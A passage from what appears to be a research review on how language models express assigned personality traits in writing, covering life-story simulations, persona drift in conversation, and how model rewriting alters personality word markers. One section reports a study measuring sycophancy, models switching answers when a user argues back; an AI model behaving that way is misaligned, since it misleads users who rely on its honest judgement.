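2. GPT-4.1 played that person in a life story interview with 24 questions, producing about 8,000 words.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the story and filled in the questionnaire for its narrator.

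The scores from the third step correlated at .75 on average with the real people's scores, ranging from .68 for conscientiousness to .83 for extraversion. When people take a longer version of the questionnaire twice, about two weeks apart, the two sets of scores correlate at about .89. Stories by Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast gave almost the same result as GPT-4.1's. The lowest averages among the ten story-writing models were about .64 for Hermes 4 405B and .65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

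Wigler and colleagues checked whether the models were simply passing on biographical details or questionnaire items. They removed the biographical details from the descriptions and asked other models to match each story to one of five descriptions. Two models that had not helped remove the details chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. No sentence in the stories closely copied a questionnaire item.

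Programs that read human text typically reach correlations of about .4 with self-reports. Wigler and colleagues warn against comparing .75 directly with these results, because GPT-4.1 wrote the stories to express a personality profile, whereas personality is only one of many influences on what people write. A correlation can rise simply because the other influences are missing. Suppose a trait contributes 1 unit of variance to some feature of a text, and mood, topic and everything else contribute 5.25. The correlation is then

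√(1 / 6.25) = .40

If everything else contributes only 0.78 units, the correlation is

√(1 / 1.78) = .75

although the trait has exactly the same effect.

The real conversations provide a closer comparison, since they come from the same people. Trait scores estimated from them correlated with the questionnaires at .05 to .42, compared with .68 to .83 for the stories. Length probably explains some of this gap, because a three-minute conversation gives a reader much less evidence of personality than an 8,000-word life story. Extreme personas can't explain it, because both sets of texts cover the same ordinary range of people.

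Wigler and colleagues also compared ten features of the stories and conversations, including warmth, vulnerability, humour and dominance. Language models rated these features on a five-point scale. People whose stories scored higher on a feature tended to score higher on it in conversation. The correlations averaged .18, with the highest for vulnerability (.27) and the lowest for humour (.08).

Nine of the ten correlations are significant at the 5% level. The paper reports all nine as significant at .005, a stricter threshold chosen to account for running ten tests, but only five of its published p-values meet that threshold. Some of the agreement may also have come from the biographical facts in the prompts, which were taken from the conversations. For example, someone who mentioned a painful divorce could seem vulnerable in both texts whatever their personality.

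Emotional people's stories shifted more between positive and negative passages, and their conversations varied more in tone from one partner to another. The correlation with emotionality was stronger in the stories (.30) than in the conversations (.17).

Not every feature is exaggerated. Sentence length in the stories was almost unrelated to personality, as it is in people's writing. It also varied little between stories, with a standard deviation of 7.5% of the mean, whereas in the real conversations the standard deviation was larger than the mean. GPT-4.1 thus expressed personality mainly through what its narrators felt and did, rather than through sentence length. Wigler and colleagues do not report the rate of "I" or hedging.

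### Why would a model exaggerate?

One possible reason is that the model echoes the prompt, as GPT-3.5 probably did in its stories. This explanation is less convincing for the life stories. Wigler and colleagues had models rate the prompts on the same features as the stories, and 54 of 90 links between a feature and a trait were stronger in the stories, so the model had added to what the prompt supplied.

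Models may also exaggerate these markers because they learned from caricatures. Novels, advice columns and descriptions of personality types portray anxious people as more obviously anxious than most of them seem in a Facebook post. Flan-PaLM's calm personas, which are uniformly happy, and the interchangeable villains in Wubuli and colleagues' study fit this explanation. No study here tests it directly. A direct test would require training similar models with and without such texts.

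The third explanation is that a model's texts vary too little in other ways, so any effect of a persona instruction looks large by comparison. A neurotic person's word use also depends on their job, their family and how their week went, but a persona defined by one adjective has none of these unless the model invents them. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each filled in a Big Five questionnaire 20 times without a persona. The standard deviations of their trait scores were between 0.11 and 0.39 points, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 across people.

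The remedy depends on the explanation. Leaving trait words out of the prompt would reduce echoes, and more varied personas would restore some of the missing variation. Neither would correct a caricature that the model had learned in training.

### Richer profiles and human examples

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that more detailed and realistic profiles make simulated personality more lifelike. In *Personality Structured Interview for Large Language Model Simulation in Personality Research*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) went further by using real people's own words. They asked 357 people 32 open-ended questions, such as what event had changed the course of their life, and put each interview transcript into a prompt for GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B. The models' questionnaire answers then showed more human-like variety and helped predict helpful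 and harmful behaviour at work.

Similarly, when GPT-4.1 wrote repeated life stories without a profile, their trait scores had an average standard deviation of about 0.12 points. With 290 different profiles, it was between about 0.55 and 0.75, close to the range among people. Rich profiles can therefore restore variety in trait scores, but these studies don't show whether they reduce the strength of word markers to human levels.

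The other remedy is to train a model on human writing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BIG5-CHAT*, began with 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with their authors' Big Five scores. They trained five versions of Llama 3 8B on these posts, one for each trait, to write as someone high or low on it. To produce dialogue, they combined each trained "expert" with an ordinary model. Both models score every possible next word, and the system chooses using

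combined score = ordinary model's score + γ × expert's score

where γ sets the expert's influence. This produced the 100,000 replies that Sun and colleagues later used for their personality vectors. Models trained on the replies showed more pronounced traits on questionnaires than prompted models did, and the correlations between their traits were closer to those in people.

An appendix to the preprint *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) reports that the replies matched human writing in their use of emotion words. Extraverted replies contained fewer negative emotion words, which fits the human correlation with self-reported extraversion (−.03) but not the one with observer-rated extraversion (.11). Neurotic replies contained fewer positive emotion words, a link that is very weak in people.

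Li and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could recognize the intended trait level in 1,000 generated posts. It was right 80% of the time for the trained experts and 59% for GPT-4o mini with a prompt. The higher figure mainly shows that the traits were easier to recognize, though Li and colleagues take it as a sign of realism. The classifier also identified the labels of real posts with 94% accuracy, which is puzzling because Schwartz and colleagues' best predictions, from thousands of words per person, would sort people into the upper and lower halves of a trait only 60% to 64% of the time. The Facebook labels may have been estimated from users' words rather than taken from questionnaires, or posts by the same people may have appeared in both training and testing. If the labels were estimated, the experts learned the patterns another program used to infer personality, and GPT-4o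 mini's 59% may be closer to how recognizable traits are in real posts.

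## Do the markers last through a conversation and across tasks?

A model's markers seem easy to disturb. After two opposite GPT-3.5 personas had each read one story by the other, most of the difference in their wording disappeared, and several markers reversed. Later studies found that the task, the role and the conversation partner all affect how a persona comes across. But most of them relied on another model's judgement instead of word counts, and none tracked word markers from one turn to the next.

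### After reading one story

Frisch and Giulianelli gave the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 two personas. The "creative" one was extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open, and the "analytical" one was the opposite on all five traits. Each agent wrote an 800-word personal story. In a second condition, the prompt also contained a story by the opposite persona. A simple classifier learned to use LIWC2007 word counts from the stories to tell the personas apart.

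The classifier was right 98.5% of the time when the agents wrote alone and 66% of the time when they had read the other persona's story. These percentages are consistent with 128 and 86 correct answers out of 130 stories. If those counts are right, the 95% interval for the second figure is about 58% to 74%, which is better than guessing but far below the first figure.

The table shows correlations between word rates and the agents' questionnaire scores, which they gave before writing.

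| Marker and trait | Writing alone | After reading the other persona's story |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion words, extraversion | .70 | −.23 |
| Anger words, extraversion | −.66 | .27 |
| Tentative words, extraversion | −.59 | .23 |
| Discrepancy words, openness | −.73 | .32 |
| Pronouns, openness | −.64 | .28 |

The rows are not independent, because the two personas differed on every trait at once. Each row mostly repeats the contrast between a cheerful writer and a hostile one. The creative persona was supposed to be neurotic, but its neuroticism score was almost as low as the analytical persona's. This probably explains why the creative persona used fewer negative emotion words when it wrote alone.

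The correlations changed sign, so the creative persona now used more anger words than the analytical one. If the two personas had converged on the same style, the correlations would have fallen to about zero. The most likely reason for the reversal is that each agent borrowed heavily from the story in its prompt. A classifier trained on the new stories can use reversed differences just as well as the original ones, so an accuracy of 66% doesn't show that any of the original markers persisted.

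The creative persona also adapted its wording more, taking up the negative emotion, sadness and discrepancy words that had marked the analytical persona. Frisch and Giulianelli suggest that the analytical persona adapted less because its prompt made it closed to experience.

The creative persona's wording was less steady than the analytical persona's, but its questionnaire answers hardly changed. The analytical persona's answers changed whenever it wrote a story. Its agreeableness score, which can range from 9 to 45, rose from 11 to 21 after it wrote alone and to 18 after it read a creative story.

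Reading one story is not much of a conversation, since the other agent never replies.

### Debates with different partners

In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o debate GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and an older 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Each pair held about 2,000 debates on questions such as whether nuclear energy is justified, and each debater had a high or low level of all five traits. The published totals imply eight or nine turns per debate, or roughly 130 to 260 words per speaker.

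Bhandari and colleagues used LIWC-22 to infer each speaker's traits from word counts. For GPT-4o, the inferred level of agreeableness matched the assigned one 68% of the time when it was paired with GPT-4o mini and 65% with Llama, but only 52% with DeepSeek. Guessing would give about 50%. No model's match rate for openness exceeded 51%.

They compare the drop with the way people adjust to the person they are talking to. But DeepSeek often failed to follow its instructions and wrote turns of very uneven length, so GPT-4o may just have had less sensible arguments to answer. They also don't explain how they converted word counts into high and low scores, so the poor result for openness could come from the scoring.

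GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama also judged the same debates. They recognized over 90% of the speakers assigned high agreeableness, openness or conscientiousness, but did much worse on speakers assigned low levels. A judge that called everyone agreeable would recognize every agreeable speaker, so the 90% is weak evidence that the speakers kept their assigned personalities. The judges agreed least about extraversion, with kappa values between .10 and .29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Extraversion is usually the easiest trait to judge from text, but a formal debate may give a speaker little chance to sound sociable.

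### From stories to chat

In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) compared tasks using five open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the models personas defined by Big Five traits, happiness, occupation or political views. Each persona answered questionnaires, wrote an 800-word story, wrote 20 Facebook updates and chatted about topics such as music and family. In the longer version of the chat, a small Llama model replied and the persona answered once more.

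GPT-4o judged everything except the questionnaires, labelling each text as, for example, introverted or extraverted. Its labels agreed fairly well with human ones on 100 examples (kappa .68). Reusens and colleagues then measured how consistent the labels were, using entropy. If a share p of the texts gets one label and the rest get the other,

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 if every text gets the same label and 1 if the labels split evenly. A 95–5 split gives .29 and an 80–20 split gives .72. For personas with assigned Big Five traits, the average entropy of the personality labels ranged from .25 for Qwen 2.5 32B to .42 for Llama 3.2 3B.

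The models were most consistent in questionnaires, stories and Facebook updates. They were less consistent in chat, where characteristics the prompt assigned were not significantly more consistent than those it left out. This could be because a question about music gives a persona little chance to show whether it is conscientious.

Consistency rose slightly in the longer chats. That doesn't mean a persona grows stronger as a conversation continues, because GPT-4o judged both answers together and so had more text to judge from. Entropy also measures how consistent the replies are, not whether they match the requested personality. A model that sounded agreeable in every reply would have an entropy of 0 even if the prompt had asked for an antagonistic character.

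### Role and style

A newer model, GPT-5.2, was also sensitive to context. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, combined three kinds of instruction:

- **Personality:** high on one Big Five trait, or no trait specified.
- **Role:** a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop, or a customer there.
- **Style:** as emotional as possible, as rational as possible, or unspecified.

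They generated 20 ten-turn dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese for each of the 54 combinations, 2,160 in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the persona's lines on each trait from 1 to 5. The table shows the estimated share of the variation in the English ratings that each instruction accounts for by itself. The rest comes from combinations of instructions and from chance.

| Trait as rated | Personality | Role | Style |
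|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

The instruction about style affected agreeableness more than the instruction to be kind and forgiving did. Even with no assigned personality, the model seemed more agreeable in the emotional style and more conscientious in the rational style. The salesperson role made the personas seem alike, except for the neurotic one.

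Neuroticism was the most stable trait. In casual chat, the neurotic persona received the maximum rating of 5 whichever style the prompt requested. Earlier models had trouble sounding neurotic, so this may be a real change. But a constant maximum rating can't show whether the persona became more or less anxious, and it makes the persona seem more like a caricature than an anxious person.

The percentages depend on how strong the instructions are. "As emotional as possible" is an extreme request, and a milder one would account for a smaller percentage. All the ratings come from models. A second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, agreed closely with Gemini on neuroticism (.90) but less on agreeableness (.50). Nagao and colleagues did not count words, so the rates of "I" or tentative words could have changed more or less than the ratings did.

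### Inconsistency or flexibility?

A persona that changes with the task is not necessarily failing, since people also behave differently at work, at a party and in an argument. Han and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, in which a model's personality ratings varied across four kinds of conversation although the word counts barely did. They draw on Whole Trait Theory, developed by the psychologists William Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme.

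The theory treats a trait as a distribution of states. A state, such as being talkative for the past hour, has the same content as a trait but lasts a shorter time. An extravert is someone whose states are extraverted on average, though they may be quiet on many occasions. According to *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model*, Fleeson found that a person's average and how much they vary around it are both stable.

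The variation is large. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites estimates that differences between people account for only 18% to 33% of the variation in Big Five states. The rest is variation within the same person over time. A single occasion therefore reveals little about someone's personality, but the average of many reveals a lot. If differences between people account for 25% of the variation, the reliability of an average over 20 occasions is

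(20 × .25) / (1 + 19 × .25) = .87

By this reasoning, a persona could sound different in every task and still have a stable personality on average, provided it keeps returning to an average of its own. If its wording mostly follows the last text in the prompt, averaging over more conversations would only reflect which partners it had talked to.

The reversed correlations in Frisch and Giulianelli's study look more like a failure to hold the persona. If flexible writers all read the same gloomy story, they would all become gloomier, but the cheerful ones would probably remain more cheerful than the rest. But in this experiment each persona read a story of the opposite kind, so the effect of the story is hard to distinguish from the loss of the persona. Having both personas read the same story would separate the two.

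We also don't know how people would do on these tests. Their linguistic habits carry over only weakly from private essays to recorded speech, and a model shouldn't have to be more consistent than people are to count as humanlike.

Comparing people and models on the same tasks would settle much of the dispute. Researchers could ask people with known trait scores to write a story, chat with a stranger and play a salesperson, then have a model do the same tasks with those people's profiles. Suppose "I" makes up 6% of neurotic people's words in stories and 3.6% in sales talk, compared with 5% and 3% for calm people. A model that reproduced all four figures would adjust to the task as people do. If both personas dropped to 3% in sales talk, the model would have adjusted to the task, but "I" would no longer distinguish the personas. Researchers should also repeat each task to see how much a writer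 varies under the same conditions, and introduce a new partner to see whether the persona's usual wording returns.

Wigler and colleagues come closest to such data. They found that emotional people vary more in tone in both simulated life stories and real conversations, which they connect with Whole Trait Theory. But because the model only generated life stories and the people only had conversations, the comparison can't show whether a model changes between tasks as people do.

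### Does a persona change what a model does?

A model might keep a persona's wording and still not act in character. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested this with 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave the models an agreeable persona and measured sycophancy, since agreeable people tend to go along with others. Each model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then answered it again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. Changing the answer counted as sycophancy. In a second test, they gave the models a disciplined persona and asked how many cards they would turn over in a gambling game.

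The researchers checked how well each measure indicated whether the model had a persona. When the model scored one standard deviation higher on the agreeableness questionnaire, the odds that it had the agreeable persona were 37 to 81 times as high, depending on prompt style. For sycophancy, they were 0.95 to 1.38 times as high. Risk-taking did not reliably indicate the disciplined persona either.

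We would expect a small effect on behaviour in people too. Wigler and colleagues put typical human correlations between personality and behaviour in such tasks at .10 to .20. If the correlation is .15 and the persona is two standard deviations more agreeable than the default model, sycophancy should rise by about 0.3 standard deviations. That would give a multiplier of about 1.35 (e^0.3), close to the highest of the three results. The other prompts may have had too little effect, but the very large change in the questionnaire answers looks the least human of the results.

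The same study tested whether the models' questionnaire answers predicted their behaviour when they had no assigned persona. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. But the prompts were generic, such as "You are a helpful assistant", so each model's trait scores probably varied too little to predict much.

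Wigler and colleagues object that the persona prompts in *The Personality Illusion* lacked detail. The paper's appendix supports this, with prompts such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." Wigler and colleagues used far longer prompts, which conveyed personality well in stories. But they did not test whether a detailed profile also affects behavior, for example by making a model more likely to give in to a user or take a risk, so their objection is plausible but unproven.

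Short prompts do sometimes change decisions. In Wubuli and colleagues' study, personas with "dark" traits changed models' moral judgements more than such traits do in people. The effect may depend on how directly the persona bears on the decision. It is easier to tell what a psychopath would do in a moral dilemma than whether a compassionate character should change its answer because a user disagrees.

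None of these experiments tests whether word markers predict behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* compares questionnaire ratings with yes-or-no answers and numbers of cards, so it has no running text in which to count "I" or "perhaps". A direct test would have each persona argue with a user at length, then check whether the personas that hedged more were also more likely to give in to the user.

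## What does a model's default style do to the markers?

When they aren't given a persona, models tend to use fewer pronouns and longer words than people do, and their texts differ less from one another. These differences have a limited effect on the markers. When a model rewrites someone's essay, "I" and negative emotion words usually remain about as closely linked to the writer's neuroticism as before, but long words no longer mark openness. These results come from models from 2022 and 2023, and the comparisons with newer models measure word rates but don't include the writers' personality scores.

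### How models write without a persona

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected 12,000 English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They showed each model roughly the first 500 words of a text, asked it to write 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with the author's own next 500. GPT-4o used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often as people did, and participle clauses, as in "smiling at the crowd, she left", 5.3 times as often. A classifier still mistook only 4.2% of the model texts for human ones. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) also found that prompting reduces such differences only marginally.

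Pronouns become rarer when people write with a model. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Essays written mostly with the model had about half as many pronouns as essays by people who didn't have it. The study counted all pronouns together, so it doesn't show how much the use of "I" fell, but the essays written mostly with the model also relied less on personal experience.

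Language models tend to use longer words than people do. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns*, AJ Alvero and colleagues compared over 150,000 college admissions essays by human applicants with over 25,000 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in answer to the same questions. The models used longer words, varied less in style, and wrote most like male applicants from privileged backgrounds. Newer models also tend to use longer words. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which compared 12 models with human peer reviewers, words averaged 6.6 letters in GPT-5 mini's reviews and 5.8 in the human reviews.

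Models' sentences are not consistently longer or shorter than people's. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, model messages averaged 18.7 words per sentence and human messages 19.9, but the difference was not significant. Among the peer reviews, Claude Haiku 4.5's were about as hard to read as people's, while Llama 3.3 70B's were far harder, partly because of unusually long sentences. The evidence is more consistent that models vary their sentence length less than people do. *“It is important to consult” a linguist* cites earlier research that found this, and Schneier on Security's *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026) reports another study with the same result.

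A model can use many different words within each text and still use the same ones in every text, so studies of vocabulary can get different results without contradicting each other. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use more words and more varied phrases than models across a large collection of texts. In one group of texts in *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, however, models scored about twice as high as people on vocabulary variety.

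Emotion words may become more common, although this depends on the dictionary used to count them. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Positive words rose by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, while the students' own revisions typically changed either count by less than 5%. But the researchers used the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which lists "arguments" as an anger word and "advice" as a trust word, so a more formal vocabulary could raise the counts without making the essays more emotional.

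### Does the style come from instruction training?

Most of a model's default style seems to come from instruction training, which teaches a model to answer questions and complete tasks after it has learned to predict text. Reinhart and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3 from before and after this step. The base versions used most features at close to human rates, while the instruction-trained versions had the same noun-heavy style as GPT-4o.

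Two differences from human writing were already present in the base versions of Llama 3. All the Llama 3 models joined clauses with words like "and" more often than people did, and used fewer downtoners, such as "barely" and "nearly". Both GPT-4o models did the opposite. Since extraverts may join clauses more often than introverts, this habit would make Llama 3 look more extraverted than GPT-4o even when neither had been given a persona. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base version, so nobody outside the company can tell when its habits arose.

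Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, looked for the origin of a model's personality in its training text. They further trained the base version of Llama 3 8B separately on 11 collections of text, such as court opinions or posts from programming forums, and gave each new model a 1,000-item personality questionnaire. They also measured five features of each collection, each as a stand-in for a trait. For example, they expected long sentences to make a model conscientious and impersonal pronouns to make it less agreeable.

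They conclude that the training text's language causes the traits, but they don't report correlations between the two. The last column below gives these correlations, calculated from their published figures.

| Feature of the training text | Trait | Expected direction | Correlation across 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Conscientiousness | Positive | .34 |
| Impersonal minus personal pronouns | Agreeableness | Negative | −.09 |
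| Share of commands | Extraversion | Positive | −.32 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Openness | Positive | −.13 |
| Variation in sentiment | Neuroticism | Positive | −.32 |

With 11 models, a correlation has to reach .60 to be significant. None does, and three are in the wrong direction. The models' scores also barely differ. Agreeableness, for instance, ranges from 2.86 to 3.14 on a five-point scale, about the spread expected by chance if the questionnaire has roughly 200 items per trait.

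Wang and colleagues suggest that long sentences produce conscientiousness only when the vocabulary is repetitive. But the model that scored highest on conscientiousness was trained on text with the second most varied vocabulary of the 11.

Human data don't support the stand-ins either. Sentence length was almost unrelated to conscientiousness in the student essays, and the average correlation between pronoun use and agreeableness is .02. The pronoun measure also counts "he" and "she" as impersonal, although writing about other people is, if anything, a sign of sociability.

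### Why a hedge may not reflect a trait

There is less evidence on how much models hedge by default, and the answer depends on which words one counts. GPT-4o used more downtoners than people did, but Reinhart and colleagues also cite earlier work in which ChatGPT used fewer words that show how sure the writer is. Models can also remove hedges when they edit. One student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", and Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps" when asked only to correct the grammar.

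A model can also avoid commitment without using hedge words. Essays on money and happiness were 69% more likely to take a neutral position when written by people who relied heavily on GPT-4o mini than by people without it. An essay that sets out both sides in confident sentences is noncommittal, but LIWC's tentative category would miss this.

When an assistant hedges, the reason may be its training rather than anything like a trait. Developers want models to avoid stating guesses as facts and to send people with worrying symptoms to a doctor. A model trained this way would write "this rash may be an allergy" but would state "Paris is the capital of France" without a hedge.

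The choice of questions can therefore swamp the effect of a persona. Suppose tentative words make up 1% of a model's answers to easy questions and 4% of its answers to hard ones, and an introverted persona adds 0.2 points to both. If 60% of the introvert's questions are hard but only 40% of the extravert's are, the difference in questions adds

(0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1) − (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.6 points

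which is three times the effect of the persona. A fair test would ask both personas the same questions, including some with no uncertainty to express.

Default hedging can still affect how a model comes across. Readers tend to see tentative writers as conscientious, so an assistant trained to be cautious could seem conscientious even without a persona.

### Continuing a student's essay

*Unstructured Minds, Predictable Machines* (Dzhubaeva, Trinley and Pissani, 2025) tested whether models could continue a text in its writer's style, using Pennebaker and King's collection of stream-of-consciousness essays. Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size read the first half of each essay and wrote 24 more sentences. In one condition, the prompt also gave the writer's Big Five profile.

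With the profile, Llama's sentences grew from 19.1 to 23.3 words on average, while those in DeepSeek's final text shortened from 16.3 to 15.6. The human baseline is itself unstable, since the students' sentences averaged 20.1 words in the first half and 13.8 in the second. To account for such variation, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) divides the gap between model and human text by the usual difference between two consecutive passages of human text.

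A trained classifier also scored the texts for personality. It gave the students' writing an average openness score of .49 and the models' writing .18 to .30, with or without the profile. Llama's writing scored .89 for extraversion without the profile and .90 with it, compared with .43 for the students' writing.

These averages can't show whether the models used the profiles. About half the students were labelled high on each trait and half low, so a model that followed every profile would raise some scores and lower others, leaving the average much the same. The correlation between each student's label and the score of the continuation would be more useful, but Dzhubaeva and colleagues do not report it. The classifier also may not suit these essays, since it rated the students at .80 for agreeableness but .37 for conscientiousness. The study did not count "I", emotion words or hedges.

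### When a model rewrites a person's text

People more often ask a model to improve a text than to continue it. *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects the markers in 2,348 of the same student essays. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and Gemini Pro each rewrote every essay once with each of two prompts, neither of which mentioned personality. One prompt asked the model to rephrase the text, and the other asked it to fix the syntax and grammar and make any other necessary revisions.

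The table shows correlations between word rates and the students' questionnaire scores, before and after rewriting.

| Marker and trait | Original | Rephrased: Gemini | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | Grammar: Gemini | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", neuroticism | .15 | −.02 | .16 | .15 | .15 | .14 | .12 |
| Negative emotion, neuroticism | .19 | .18 | .20 | .21 | .15 | .21 | .18 |
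| Anger, neuroticism | .07 | .06 | .07 | .05 | .06 | .07 | .06 |
| Positive emotion, extraversion | .10 | .09 | .12 | .10 | .05 | .11 | .09 |
| Swearing, agreeableness | −.12 | −.03 | −.06 | −.03 | −.08 | −.08 | −.08 |
| Swearing, conscientiousness | −.11 | −.01 | −.07 | −.03 | −.05 | −.09 | −.08 |
| Long words, openness | .09 | .04 | .00 | .04 | .07 | −.01 | .03 |

Negative emotion words remained linked to neuroticism in all six rewrites, and "I" remained linked to it in five. The exception was Gemini's rephrasing, possibly because it removed many references to the writer.

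Sourati and colleagues say that some links disappeared when they only became non-significant. After correcting for 120 tests, a correlation had to reach about .073 to be significant. The link between anger words and neuroticism started at about that level and fell slightly below it, so it barely changed. The loss of the links for swearing and long words is more convincing. Models may remove profanity and replace plain words with longer ones, whoever the writer is.

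The table in *Secret Keepers* omits tentative words and sentence length. In the larger set of these essays, the strongest correlation for tentative words was only −.06, and the test would probably have missed a correlation that weak even before the essays were rewritten.

The researchers also trained classifiers to label the original essays high or low on each trait, then applied them to the rewrites. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines the share of true cases they find with the share of their labels that are correct, fell from .658 to .602. The same group's later paper puts random guessing at .514, so the classifiers lost about 39% of their advantage over guessing (.056 / .144), although Sourati and colleagues call such declines slight.

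The classifiers were trained on unedited essays, so some of the 39% decline may reflect the unfamiliar style of the rewrites rather than lost information. Training new classifiers on the rewrites would show how much information remained.

### Less variety, and a shift toward one profile

The later paper, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3 70B and added other kinds of text. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026. Rewriting generally reduced the variance in writing complexity, and the significant reductions ranged from 21% to 50%. In one case, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of research abstracts, the variance rose, though not significantly.

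GPT-3.5's rewrites also led classifiers to rate the students as more open, more agreeable and less extraverted than their questionnaire scores indicated. Longer words and less swearing would explain the higher ratings for openness and agreeableness. A model's default style can therefore hide a writer's personality and suggest a different one.

The correlation between pronoun use and extraversion went from .064 to .055 after rewriting. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives this as an example of a link that rewriting weakened. But with about 2,300 essays, each figure is uncertain by about .04 in either direction, so the difference is no evidence of weakening.

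Rewriting by a model can lower every writer's rate of a word without weakening the word's correlation with a trait. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% even when asked for minimal edits. Suppose "I" averages 10% of words, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and correlates .15 with neuroticism. If a model halves every writer's rate, the correlation stays at .15 because the writers keep their order and relative distances. But a program that compares the rewritten texts with unedited writing would place the average writer 1.67 standard deviations too low on "I", and so estimate neuroticism 0.25 standard deviations too low (1.67 × .15).

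Mixing edited and unedited texts does more damage. If the model edits half the texts, chosen at random, the average covariance between "I" and neuroticism is .15 × (3 + 1.5) / 2 = 0.34. The variance of "I" across all the texts is (3² + 1.5²) / 2 + 2.5² = 11.9, where 2.5 is each group's distance from the overall average. The correlation falls to

0.34 / √11.9 = .10

If the people who used the model were also about 0.3 standard deviations more neurotic than the rest, the link would disappear entirely.

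Such mixtures are already common. Abdulhai and colleagues report that a detection program classified 21% of peer reviews at a leading machine learning conference in 2026 as model-written. Researchers who collect new text to study personality will need to know which writers had help from a model and what kind of editing it did.
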